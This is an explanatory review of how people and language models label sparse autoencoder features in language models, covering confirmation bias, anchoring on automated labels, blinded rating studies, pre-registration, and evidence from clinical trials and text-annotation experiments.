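# Blinding, pre-registration and anchoring controls when people and models label neural network features

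## How features are labelled and how an interpreter can go wrong

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. With language models, they often split the internal activity into thousands of separate parts, called features, and give each one a short label such as "Arabic script". A person or another language model writes the label after reading pieces of text on which the feature was active. The label is a hypothesis, so it needs a test. The interpreter (the person or model that writes or judges the label) usually already has some idea of what a sensible feature looks like, may have read someone else's guess, and often chooses the test as well.

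Other sciences have procedures for this situation. Blinding withholds any information that could sway the judge. Pre-registration creates a dated record of hypotheses, measures and decision rules before anyone has seen the test data. How much these procedures can improve feature labels depends on where the labelling errors arise.

### What a feature is

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations. It would be convenient if each number had its own meaning. Mostly it does not. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To get cleaner units they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activations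 as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations for one token and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, a list of numbers as long as $\mathbf{x}$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly the feature is active on this token. Training penalises errors in the sum. It also penalises total activity, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any one token. A feature "fires" on a token when its $f_i$ is above zero and is silent otherwise.

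An SAE's dictionary of features is much larger than the list of activations it rewrites. The SAE examined in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 16,384 features to represent 3,584 activations. Typically, fewer than 1% of an SAE's features fire on a given input. Training doesn't label the features. Each one is a numbered direction with a record of where it fires, and an interpreter has to work out what it represents.

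### The labelling routine

To label a feature, such as feature 3450 in one of the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, researchers run a large body of text through the model, note where the feature fires, and sort the passages by how strongly it fires. The passages at the top of the list, called the top-activating examples, are usually the first thing an interpreter sees. For feature 3450 they are in Arabic script, so the label seems obvious.

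Few projects can afford to have a person label every feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of text, showed the model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature with the firing tokens marked, and asked for a short description. A scoring model then used the description to predict which excerpts the feature fires on. They estimated that labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows such automated labels alongside the examples, so a visitor can easily read the label before looking at any evidence.

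Small projects follow much the same steps. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use tools, summarises a feature's top-activating examples and derives a candidate label from the summary, using Neuronpedia's description only as a cross-check. The paper presents its labels as reading aids, but its final check compares each label with the same top-activating examples it was derived from.

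Feature 3450 got a much stricter check, because Arabic script is a definite set of characters that a program can recognise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Someone who read only the strongest examples would have seen a feature that fires almost exclusively on Arabic script. In a random sample of text, the feature also did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature fired on those instead.

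The researchers chose this feature partly because it was easy to check. They note that a simple program of this kind would be hard to define for most features, such as one for text about fantasy games.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from top-activating examples tend to be concise and accurate about those examples but miss the rest of what the feature does. Sampling examples evenly across the range of activation strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) add that interpreting features from top-activating examples depends on the interpreter's prior beliefs. They cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators found very different meanings in the same directions inside the language model BERT, depending on which collection of text the examples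 came from. People can also find plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions, so a plausible label is weak evidence that the feature is a real unit within the model.

### Two ways for a label to fail

A label can fail to match its feature in two ways. The feature may fire on an input that the label does not cover (firing outside the label), or it may stay silent on an input that the label does cover (silence inside the label). The 19% of feature 3450's firing that falls on other text is an example of firing outside the label, and the missed "al-" prefixes are examples of silence inside it.

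The literature has no settled names for these errors. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, use "false positive" for a case that the hypothesis wrongly includes. For a feature label, that is an input that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses the term for an input that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label, such as a sentence about a sculpture that strongly activates a supposed reasoning feature. Both usages are consistent, but the first treats the label as the detector under test and the second treats the feature as the detector.

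The two errors can differ greatly in size. Suppose a feature fires on citations of court decisions, and an interpreter labels it "legal writing". In a sample of 10,000 excerpts, the feature fires on 100, and the label fits 95 of those and 155 others.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 95 | 155 | 250 |
| Label does not fit | 5 | 9,745 | 9,750 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

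The label "legal writing" is over-broad because the feature fires on only 38% of the excerpts that fit it. The feature doesn't fire on most contracts, statutes and wills. The label still scores well on other measures. All of the top ten examples fit it, and it covers 95% of the feature's firing. Label and feature also agree on 98.4% of the whole sample, since most excerpts have nothing to do with law and the feature doesn't fire on them.

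The names of the measures are as confusing as the names of the errors. Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier, so its recall here is 95% and its precision is 38%. Bricken and colleagues would call the 95% specificity, meaning how often the context is present when the feature is on, and the 38% sensitivity, meaning how often the feature is on when the context is present. A reader who sees one high figure in a paper needs to know which of the two it is.

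Which error matters more depends on what the label is for. A safety team that uses a feature labelled "deception" as an alarm will miss deception if the feature doesn't fire on it. If the team instead takes the feature's firing as proof that a model is deceiving someone, it will make a false accusation when the feature fires without any deception.

### Testing only what should agree

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. He asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers, and told them whether each set obeyed the rule. The rule was "numbers in increasing order", but most students thought of something narrower, such as "increasing by two", and proposed sets like 8, 10, 12, which fitted both rules and so always got a yes. Six students got the rule right at their first announcement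 and 22 got it wrong. For every set that agreed with their own ideas, the six had proposed an average of 1.79 sets that conflicted with them, compared with 0.24 for the 22.

Klayman and Ha showed that the advice people often draw from this result, to look for cases that contradict one's hypothesis, is too simple. Wason's students tested cases they expected to have the property, and this "positive test strategy" failed because their guesses were narrower than the rule. The same strategy works when the guess is too broad. A student who guesses "increasing by two" when the rule is "consecutive even numbers" will find the mistake by trying 1, 3, 5, which fits the guess but not the rule. Trying sets that do not fit the guess would never expose it.

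Klayman and Ha also separate two kinds of positive test. One can pick a case that fits the hypothesis and see whether it has the property, or pick a case known to have the property and see whether it fits the hypothesis. The labelling routine relies almost entirely on this last kind, since the interpreter starts from text on which the feature fires. In the court-citation example, the choice of test decides nearly everything:

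| Excerpt drawn at random from those | Error it can expose | Chance per excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| on which the feature fires | firing outside the label | 5% |
| that fit the label | silence inside the label | 62% |
| on which the feature is silent | silence inside the label | 1.6% |
| that do not fit the label | firing outside the label | 0.05% |

An interpreter who reads ten random firing excerpts has a 58% chance of finding that all of them fit, and reading more will never reveal the 155 legal excerpts on which the feature does not fire. Two random excerpts of legal writing would include at least one of these 86% of the time. Looking for legal writing and checking whether the feature fires is also a positive test, the kind usually criticised as confirmation bias, but it is the test the interpreter most needs. This agrees with Klayman and Ha's general result that when a property is rare,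 as SAE features are almost by construction, and the hypothesis is about the right size or too large, cases that fit the hypothesis are more likely to refute it than cases that do not.

Language models also tend to test examples that fit their own hypothesis. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven models a version of Wason's task with 45 turns and a wider set of rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful, found the rule in 73% of games and proposed 0.66 sets that conflicted with its hypothesis for every set that agreed. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode found the rule in 41% of games, with a ratio of 0.14, lower than that of Wason's unsuccessful students. Instructions borrowed from studies of people, such as asking the model to think of counterexamples, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These models are well behind the best of late 2026.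 The experiment also emphasises broad hidden rules, as Wason's did, so it does not show how a model would handle a label that is too broad.

### Anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the pull of a starting value on a later estimate anchoring. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. If a number known to be random can anchor people, an automated label, which is often roughly right, presumably can too.

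A little direct evidence from feature labelling comes from Kim and colleagues, who watched three experts use a tool that shows a feature's firing examples together with phrases on which several automated labels agree. One expert read the phrases first. For one feature, the expert read the phrase "missing", searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the automated labels as inadequate. On a closer look later, the expert saw that the examples did express the idea, in paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and reversed the judgement. The same thing happened with two more features. The other two experts, who formed their own idea from the examples before reading the phrases, made no such reversals. Because there were only three experts and they chose their own order of work, these observations illustrate the effect but cannot measure its size. They do show that an anchor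 can narrow what a person looks for without making them agree with the machine.

An interpreter's own first guess can also act as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which is 40,320. The median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same product starting from 1 gave a median answer of 512. Both groups seem to have worked out the first few steps and then adjusted too little. Something similar may have happened in Wason's experiment, where 18 of the 22 students whose first rule was wrong had given at least part of that rule as the reason for their first proposal. An interpreter who starts with the ten strongest examples faces much the same risk, and hiding the automated label does not reduce it.

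### Room to adjust afterwards

Three of Wason's students announced the same wrong rule more than once in different words. Interpreters have more room to do this, because English phrases are imprecise. If the label "legal writing" does badly on contracts, an interpreter can decide that it meant case law all along. Revising the label is good science if the interpreter then tests the new version on fresh examples, but it is a mistake to count the examples that prompted the revision as evidence for it. Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and revising a label to fit the results of its own test is an easy way to do so without noticing.

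How well a label appears to fit also depends on the cut-off for counting a feature as active. For feature 3450, the share of firing on Arabic script is 81% if any activity counts and 98% if only activity above 5 counts. Bricken and colleagues report both numbers and explain why strong activity matters more. A less careful author could choose the cut-off after seeing the results and report only the higher number.

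### Which procedure answers which bias

Several remedies concern which examples an interpreter uses. The interpreter does not see held-out examples until the label is final. A hard negative is an input that closely resembles those that activate the feature but does not activate it, such as a contract in the court-citation case. Counterexample search means constructing inputs to try to prove a label wrong, whereas the other tests sample from existing text.

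| Source of bias | How it shows up in labelling | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only cases expected to agree | Rereading strong firing examples and finding the label in all of them | Excerpts that fit the label, hard negatives, counterexample search |
| Anchoring on a suggestion | Reading an automated label, then looking for it in the examples | Hiding the suggestion until the interpreter has written a label |
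| Expectations about a feature's source | Rating features from a favoured method more kindly | Hiding the origin |
| Changing the label after results | Crediting a reworded label with the examples that prompted it | Fixing the label, then using held-out examples |
| Changing the test after results | Choosing a cut-off or score once the numbers are in | Pre-registration |

These procedures cannot replace one another. An interpreter who knows nothing about a feature's origin and has seen no suggested label will still write "legal writing" if the only evidence is ten passages full of court citations. Pre-registering a test that uses only firing examples would commit the interpreter to the wrong test.

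Calling a study "blind" doesn't fully describe it, because researchers can hide at least three different things. The first is the feature's origin, such as whether it came from an SAE or is an ordinary neuron. Blinded rating studies usually hide this. The second is the suggested label. Hiding it protects someone who is writing a label from anchoring, but someone judging that label has to see it. The third is the score or the hypothesis, meaning how well a label did on an automatic test or which result the researchers hope for.

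A study can hide some of this information and leave the rest visible. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a label and two similar texts and had to pick the text on which the feature fires. They saw the label because it was being tested, but not the name of the method that had produced it, the feature's number or the correct answer. Kim and colleagues needed a reference set for grading their experts' judgements of 233 features. One author and a language model each judged the features independently, without seeing the experts' answers. The author then read the model's written reasons before settling the final judgement, which was therefore blind to the experts' answers but could have been anchored by the model's.

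## Blinded human ratings of features

Researchers have used blinding mostly to compare one kind of feature with another. A team that builds a new type of SAE wants to know whether people find its features easier to understand, and the raters are often the team's own members. Hiding which features came from the new SAE prevents raters from favouring it on purpose and makes them less likely to favour it by accident.

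### Features against neurons

Bricken and colleagues used a blinded rating to ask whether a typical SAE feature is easier to interpret than a typical neuron. Adam Jermyn, a coauthor, scored a random set of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The team had first removed 168 of the dictionary's 4,096 features because they never fired in 100 million examples, and another 292 because they fired on fewer than one example in a million. The ratings apply only to the remaining 3,636 features.

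In earlier work the team had looked mostly at top-activating examples, where a neuron with several unrelated meanings can seem to have only one. This time they divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the whole unit and then scored individual intervals against it with a rubric:

| What the rater scored | Points |
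|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the tokens on which the unit fires fit the interpretation | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those next tokens do not fit, whether the size of the effect separates them from the ones that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 and not 15, because full marks for the next tokens leave the fourth item with nothing to ask about.

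Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. The team counted anything above 8 as quite interpretable, but described that cut-off as very subjective. Intervals from the same unit share an interpretation, so the effective sample is smaller than 412, but the 12-point gap is far too large for sampling error to explain.

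The interpretations fitted intervals with strong activity better than those with weak activity, as with the Arabic script feature. The paper suggests that this may be because a feature's direction lies at a slight angle to the direction the network uses, so that weak activity picks up unrelated text.

Raters using the rubric cannot tell whether a feature fails to fire on some text that fits its label, because they see only text on which it fires. Suppose a rater gives the label "legal writing" to the feature from the court-citation example. The rater is confident (3 points), every firing example fits (5), and so do the next tokens (3). Only the last item could count against the label, and a score of 1 out of 3 on it still gives a total of 12, the median in the study.

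The team also rated features from a control network, which they made by randomly shuffling the trained network's weights. Some of these features scored 0, and the rest clustered above 0 but below the real features. Automated scoring rated the control features above the real ones, because many control features fire on a single token and are trivial to describe. The rubric's item on next tokens may explain part of the disagreement. A shuffled network has learned nothing about which token follows which, so a single-token feature could get full marks on every other item and still score only about 11.

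### One type of autoencoder against another

Neurons and features differ so much that even a rough measure can distinguish them. Differences between two types of SAE are harder to detect. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared standard SAEs with a new design, the Gated SAE. Standard training penalizes total activity, which pushes the activations of features that should be on below their proper level. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is on and how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first computation. At many places in the network, it needed half as many active features as a standard SAE to reconstruct the activations equally well. The researchers wanted to know whether people found its features at least as easy to interpret.

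They trained standard and Gated SAEs at 15 places in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and at 12 places in Google's Gemma-7B. Each place is a combination of a layer and a site, which is the part of the layer whose activations the SAE reconstructs. For Pythia, five raters each judged one standard and one Gated feature from every place, 150 features in all. For Gemma, seven raters judged 192 features, with one rater judging a double set. Raters saw the features in random order and weren't told which SAE, layer or site each came from. They looked for an explanation of each feature, especially of its strongest examples, wrote it down if they found one, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was interpretable.

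Some raters say "Yes" more readily than others, and some layers may have clearer features than others. To remove both effects, the authors compared each Gated feature with a standard feature from the same model, layer, site and rater. They counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. Across the 171 pairs, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. This difference is equivalent to about one Gated feature in eight moving up a step, for example from "Maybe" to "Yes".

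For this estimate, a one-sided test of whether Gated features were better gave p = .060; a two-sided test would give about .12. The difference was not significant for either model alone (p = .15 for Pythia and .13 for Gemma). The interval supports the authors' conclusion that Gated features are at least comparable to standard ones, but it does not establish whether they are better. Judging by the width of the interval, a study would need about 390 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13.

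The raters also knew which features came from Gemma's attention site, because a debugging problem led them to judge those features in a separate batch. This lapse in blinding probably did little harm, since both features in a pair came from the same site and knowing it gave no reason to prefer one of them.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, repeated the design with three types of SAE. Besides Gated SAEs, they tested TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features, and their own JumpReLU SAEs, which set to zero any feature whose activation falls below a learned threshold. They chose 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, covering three layers, three sites and three levels of sparsity for each type. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE in random order, giving 405 ratings. This time the raters saw examples from the whole range of activation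 strengths and judged whether the feature mostly had a single meaning. The three types received similar ratings.

The finding in *Jumping Ahead* that ratings were similar across SAE types is imprecise. Each type had 135 ratings, and if these were independent, the share of "Yes" answers for two types could differ by up to about 12 percentage points through chance alone. The paper reports an interval for each type's ratings but not the paired differences that made the Gated study more sensitive. The human study also lacked a group of features that ought to score badly, which would have helped show whether the raters marked down poor features. The automated evaluation included a randomly initialised SAE, which scored markedly worse than the trained ones, but the human raters did not judge any of its features.

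### Checking automatic scores against people

Some recent studies instead use blinded raters to check whether an automatic score agrees with human judgement. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent called DAFI that describes the text a feature fires on, the output the feature promotes, and the relation between the two. For example, a feature might fire on words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". A language model then scores the description of the relation from 1 to 5.

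Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the same descriptions for 40 features. They did not see the model's scores, its reasons or each other's answers. Their ratings of how plausible the relation was had a Spearman correlation of 0.865, where 1 would mean that they put the features in exactly the same order. They also agreed for 92.5% of the features on whether the description deserved at least 4 points. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

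$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. The reported kappa of 0.826 implies that $p_e$ was about 57%. The researchers agreed less on the kind of relation. They chose among three options (the same concept at both ends, two different concepts with a link, or no coherent link) and gave the same answer for 70% of features, a kappa of 0.576.

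The automatic score matched one researcher's pass decisions on 38 of the 40 features and the other's on 37 (92.5%). With so few features, 92.5% agreement is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 97%. Liu and colleagues also picked the sample to include low, middle and high scores, and clear failures and successes are easy to agree on. On a set of 250 features, they had a second language model repeat the scoring without seeing the original model's scores or reasons. The two models' pass decisions agreed for 80.4% of features.

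A more basic limit is that both researchers had to read DAFI's description to rate it. Even with the scores hidden, the same text could shift both their ratings in the same direction. This would raise their agreement with each other, and possibly with the model, without making any of the ratings more accurate.

Annotators in *SAEExplainer* chose between two texts, and each choice had a correct answer. An annotator who somehow recognised the paper's own method therefore could not have favoured it by being generous, though extra effort might have helped it a little. Each annotator judged 50 features. With labels from the paper's method, they chose correctly 43.67 times on average, more often than with any other method's labels. Guessing would give 25.

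*C²R* (2026) also had three annotators write explanations and predict activations for 30 features, a task that researchers usually give to a language model. The features came from a standard SAE and the paper's modified version, and the description of the study does not mention hiding which version a feature came from. The annotators' 1,350 predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but the scores calculated from these predictions, which researchers go on to use, had a correlation of only 0.74.

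### What the raters could still see

| Study | Hidden from the raters | Visible to the raters | Comparison that this protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Whether a unit was a feature or a neuron | Firing examples, likely next tokens | Features with neurons |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Type of SAE, layer and (mostly) site | Firing examples | Gated with standard SAEs |
| *Jumping Ahead* | Type of SAE | Firing examples, summary information | Three types of SAE |
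| Liu and colleagues | Automatic scores and reasons, the other rater's answers | The machine's description | Automatic score with human judgement |
| *SAEExplainer* | Method, feature number, correct answer | A label and two texts | Labelling methods |

In the three studies that hid a feature's origin, raters wrote their own interpretation and then judged it on examples they had already seen. None of them tested the interpretation on new text. If raters find patterns too easily, scores rise for every type of feature, so comparisons between types can still be fair but the absolute scores will be too high. Blinding therefore supports the finding that features score higher than neurons more strongly than it supports the finding that the median feature interval deserves 12 points out of 14.

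Even the comparison between features and neurons depends on raters being unable to guess which they are scoring, and Jermyn could probably guess often. A rater who sees a mixture of unrelated text will suspect a neuron. This is harmless to some extent, because such a mixture justifies a low score whatever the unit is. In doubtful cases, however, a rater may search longer for a pattern when they suspect a feature than when they suspect a neuron, which would bias the scores in favor of features.

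Features give raters fewer hints about which type of SAE they came from. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention that standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active features, because they have no threshold to silence them, so a rater who saw a feature's weakest activity might have had a clue to its source. According to *Jumping Ahead*, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. But these features make up less than 0.06% of any dictionary, so a sample of 405 features would most likely contain none.

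The way a study presents its examples can also give unintended clues. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined automated tests on Neuronpedia in which the strongest token always sits ninth in a firing example. A rule that checked only whether the ninth token was marked reached 97.9% balanced accuracy without reading the label. In human studies, researchers could check the blinding by asking raters to guess each feature's origin after scoring it. With 342 ratings, as in the Gated study, blind guessing between two types would nearly always be 45% to 55% correct, so a much higher figure would show that the blinding had failed.

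Using authors as raters adds a different problem. Jermyn helped write the rubric and draft the paper. Expertise helps, because many features respond to things an untrained reader could easily miss, such as programming syntax or the middle of a word. But experts who share a theory also share expectations about what a proper feature looks like, and hiding a feature's origin doesn't remove those expectations. With a single rater, we also can't tell how much the scores depend on that person. Liu and colleagues could measure this because they had two raters. Agreement fell from 92.5% on pass decisions to 70% on the type of relation, which suggests that the rater's influence varies a great deal with the question.

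### How much blinding changes in medicine and biology

None of these studies had people rate the same features both with and without knowing their origin, so they can't show how much blinding changed the ratings. Medicine has better evidence, because some clinical trials have both blinded and unblinded assessors evaluate the same patients.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial they calculated the odds ratio (the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group) from each set of assessments, and then compared the two:

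$$\text{ratio of odds ratios} = \frac{\text{odds ratio from unblinded assessors}}{\text{odds ratio from blinded assessors}}$$

A value below 1 means that the unblinded assessors saw a larger benefit. The average was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Suppose that blinded assessors find unhealed wounds in 40 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 controls. If unblinded assessors had the average bias and reported the same number for the controls, they would report unhealed wounds in about 30 treated patients instead of 40. Values for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors did not see a larger benefit.

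This bias existed even though blinded and unblinded assessors agreed fairly well, on a median of 78% of patients in the 12 trials with the necessary data. Changing the judgement of about 3% of patients in a typical trial would have removed the bias. Most disagreements cancel out, but a few in the same direction are enough to distort a comparison. High agreement between raters, or between a rater and a language model, is therefore weak evidence that a feature study is free of bias.

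Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which the assessors had clearly found out which treatment a patient received, for instance because ceramic material showed up on an X-ray. Researchers comparing features with neurons can't make the equivalent exclusion, because the clue that would unblind a rater is what the rater has to judge. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also tested whether the bias was worse when the unblinded assessor was more involved in the trial, which is relevant to using authors as raters. They found no significant association (P = 0.60), but 21 trials are too few to rule one out.

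Bias should matter more when the outcome leaves room for opinion. The average ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the trend was not significant. A wider review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, found a similar pattern. Across pooled studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, blinding the assessors made no difference (a ratio of 1.01). For subjective outcomes alone, unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits on yes-or-no outcomes, continuous scales and time until an event, although the yes-or-no figure comes from Hróbjartsson and colleagues' own data. Deciding whether a feature is "mostly" about one thing is clearly subjective, while picking the text that makes it fire, as in *SAEExplainer*, is much closer to objective, though it may be hard.

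More recent estimates of the effect are smaller. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies of trials that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors and got a ratio of 0.86, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.92. At that ratio, unblinded assessors in the wound example would report 36 treated patients with unhealed wounds instead of 40. Comparisons between separate blinded and unblinded trials gave a similar ratio of 0.82, but the one study that adjusted for other differences between the trials found no effect (1.04, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.22). Pitre and colleagues rated the within-trial evidence as moderately certain and the adjusted result as very uncertain. The within-trial ratio of 0.86 is probably the best available guide to how hiding the origin affects a judgement.

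Biology offers a looser comparison, but one that is in some ways closer to interpretability because the researchers often make the observations themselves. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) matched 83 blinded experiments in evolutionary biology with similar unblinded ones. The unblinded experiment had the larger effect in 53 pairs. On average, its effect was about 27% larger, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations (interval 0.025 to 0.55). Holman and colleagues warn that the paired experiments may have differed in other ways, so the lack of blinding need not explain the difference.

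Biases of this size would matter a great deal for some feature ratings and hardly at all for others. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found an advantage of 0.13 for Gated features, which adds up to about 22 steps on the "No", "Maybe", "Yes" scale over 171 pairs. Raters who knew the features' origins could have produced all of it by moving 22 of their 342 ratings (6%) one step in the new method's favour. That share is within the 1% to 7% of patients who accounted for the bias in the middle half of Hróbjartsson and colleagues' trials, so the result would have been close to worthless without blinding. Bricken and colleagues reported a much larger difference, between medians of 0 and 12. Even a rater who guessed the origin of every unit would have had to misjudge most of them to produce it.

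## What happens when annotators see a machine's suggestion first

Hiding a feature's origin does not stop an automated label from influencing an interpreter who has already read it. To measure that influence, researchers would have to show the label to a random group of interpreters and hide it from the rest. No published study of feature labelling appears to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from text annotation, where people also read short texts and decide which description fits, often with a language model's suggested categories on the screen.

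### How far suggestions move people

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, recruited four experts to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert went through two transcripts of about 44 paragraphs and assigned topics to every paragraph from a list of 20. For one transcript the expert saw GPT-4's choices and could correct them. For the other, the expert worked alone. The researchers measured agreement with the model by Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure described earlier:

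| Expert | Kappa without suggestions | Kappa with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.439 | 0.715 |

All four experts agreed more with the model when they could see its suggestions, but the increase ranged from 0.03 to 0.55. Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, calculated by treating every paragraph as a separate piece of evidence. A paired test on the four experts' averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the average increase of 0.28 is a rough estimate.

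The suggestions also made the model appear more accurate. Its precision was 44.0% and its recall 57.7% when scored against the labels of experts who had worked alone, but 71.4% and 79.5% against the labels of those who had seen its suggestions. The model's answers for each transcript were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the experts' labels.

An earlier stage of the study was closer to writing feature labels, because the experts had to come up with the topics themselves. The two who saw the model's list mostly kept, merged or deleted its topics, and their combined list had 12. The combined list from the two who worked alone had 27. All four then agreed on a final 20, including five that the model had missed, such as policing and surveillance. Two people per group are too few to tell how much of the difference in length came from the suggestions.

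A larger experiment found a similar effect on the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered study in which 410 crowdworkers labelled quotes from community conversations. The main set had 200 quotes about health and vaccine decisions in New York and 20 possible labels. Each person worked under one condition. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's labels as "Suggested tags", as "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted in the form. Five people labelled each quote under each condition.

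Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. Telling annotators that the labels came from an AI did not prevent this increase. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five annotators was 8% without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted the labels.

GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues switched to an answer key made with its help. The score of Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions also changed which reasons for vaccine decisions seemed common in the community. "Basing decisions on data" had only four quotes in the unaided labels but 19 in the labels made with GPT-4's text suggestions.

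The two studies found opposite effects on speed. Choi's experts read 225 words per minute with suggestions and 96 without, excluding one expert whose work was interrupted. Schroeder's crowdworkers took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, contrary to the pre-registered prediction. They may have spent part of the extra time answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. The crowdworkers with suggestions also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions testing basic understanding. An interpreter's confidence in their label is therefore poor evidence that an automated label didn't influence them.

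### A study that found little difference

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. Two annotators checked a model's labels for 40 Polish texts, deciding which of 24 emotions and other qualities each text might evoke. They agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then hid the model's labels and asked the annotators to judge independently. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts.

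The order of the two conditions makes this result hard to interpret. The annotators had already seen the model's labels for 40 texts when they began working without them, and they had no written definitions of "calm" or "inspiring". They could easily have learned the model's standards and kept applying them.

Vicente and Matute (2023) demonstrated this kind of carry-over in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. People classified simulated tissue samples with advice from a supposed AI that always made the same type of mistake, and they kept making that mistake after the advice stopped. A fair comparison would have given half the annotators the blind condition first.

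The study is also small, with 40 texts. If each text counts as one observation, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a moderate anchoring effect could go undetected. Langner and colleagues do not give a figure for the slight decrease.

### Anchoring or good advice

People might move towards a model's suggestions because the suggestions are good. Choi and colleagues reject this explanation because the two conditions differed only in whether the experts saw suggestions. That shows the suggestions caused the extra agreement, but not that they made the experts' judgements worse. An expert with 20 topics to consider for every paragraph will overlook some, and a correct suggestion can remind them of one they missed.

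Such omissions can be common. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, revised a set of labels for the language-learning company Duolingo that record what a sentence reveals about its speaker, for example that they are a vegetarian. The original human annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly, but for most labels they had missed many of the sentences that should have had it, often around half. The sample overrepresents cases where the model and the annotators disagreed, so the usual rate of omissions is probably lower. Still, annotators who see a model's suggestions can agree with it more because they are making fewer mistakes.

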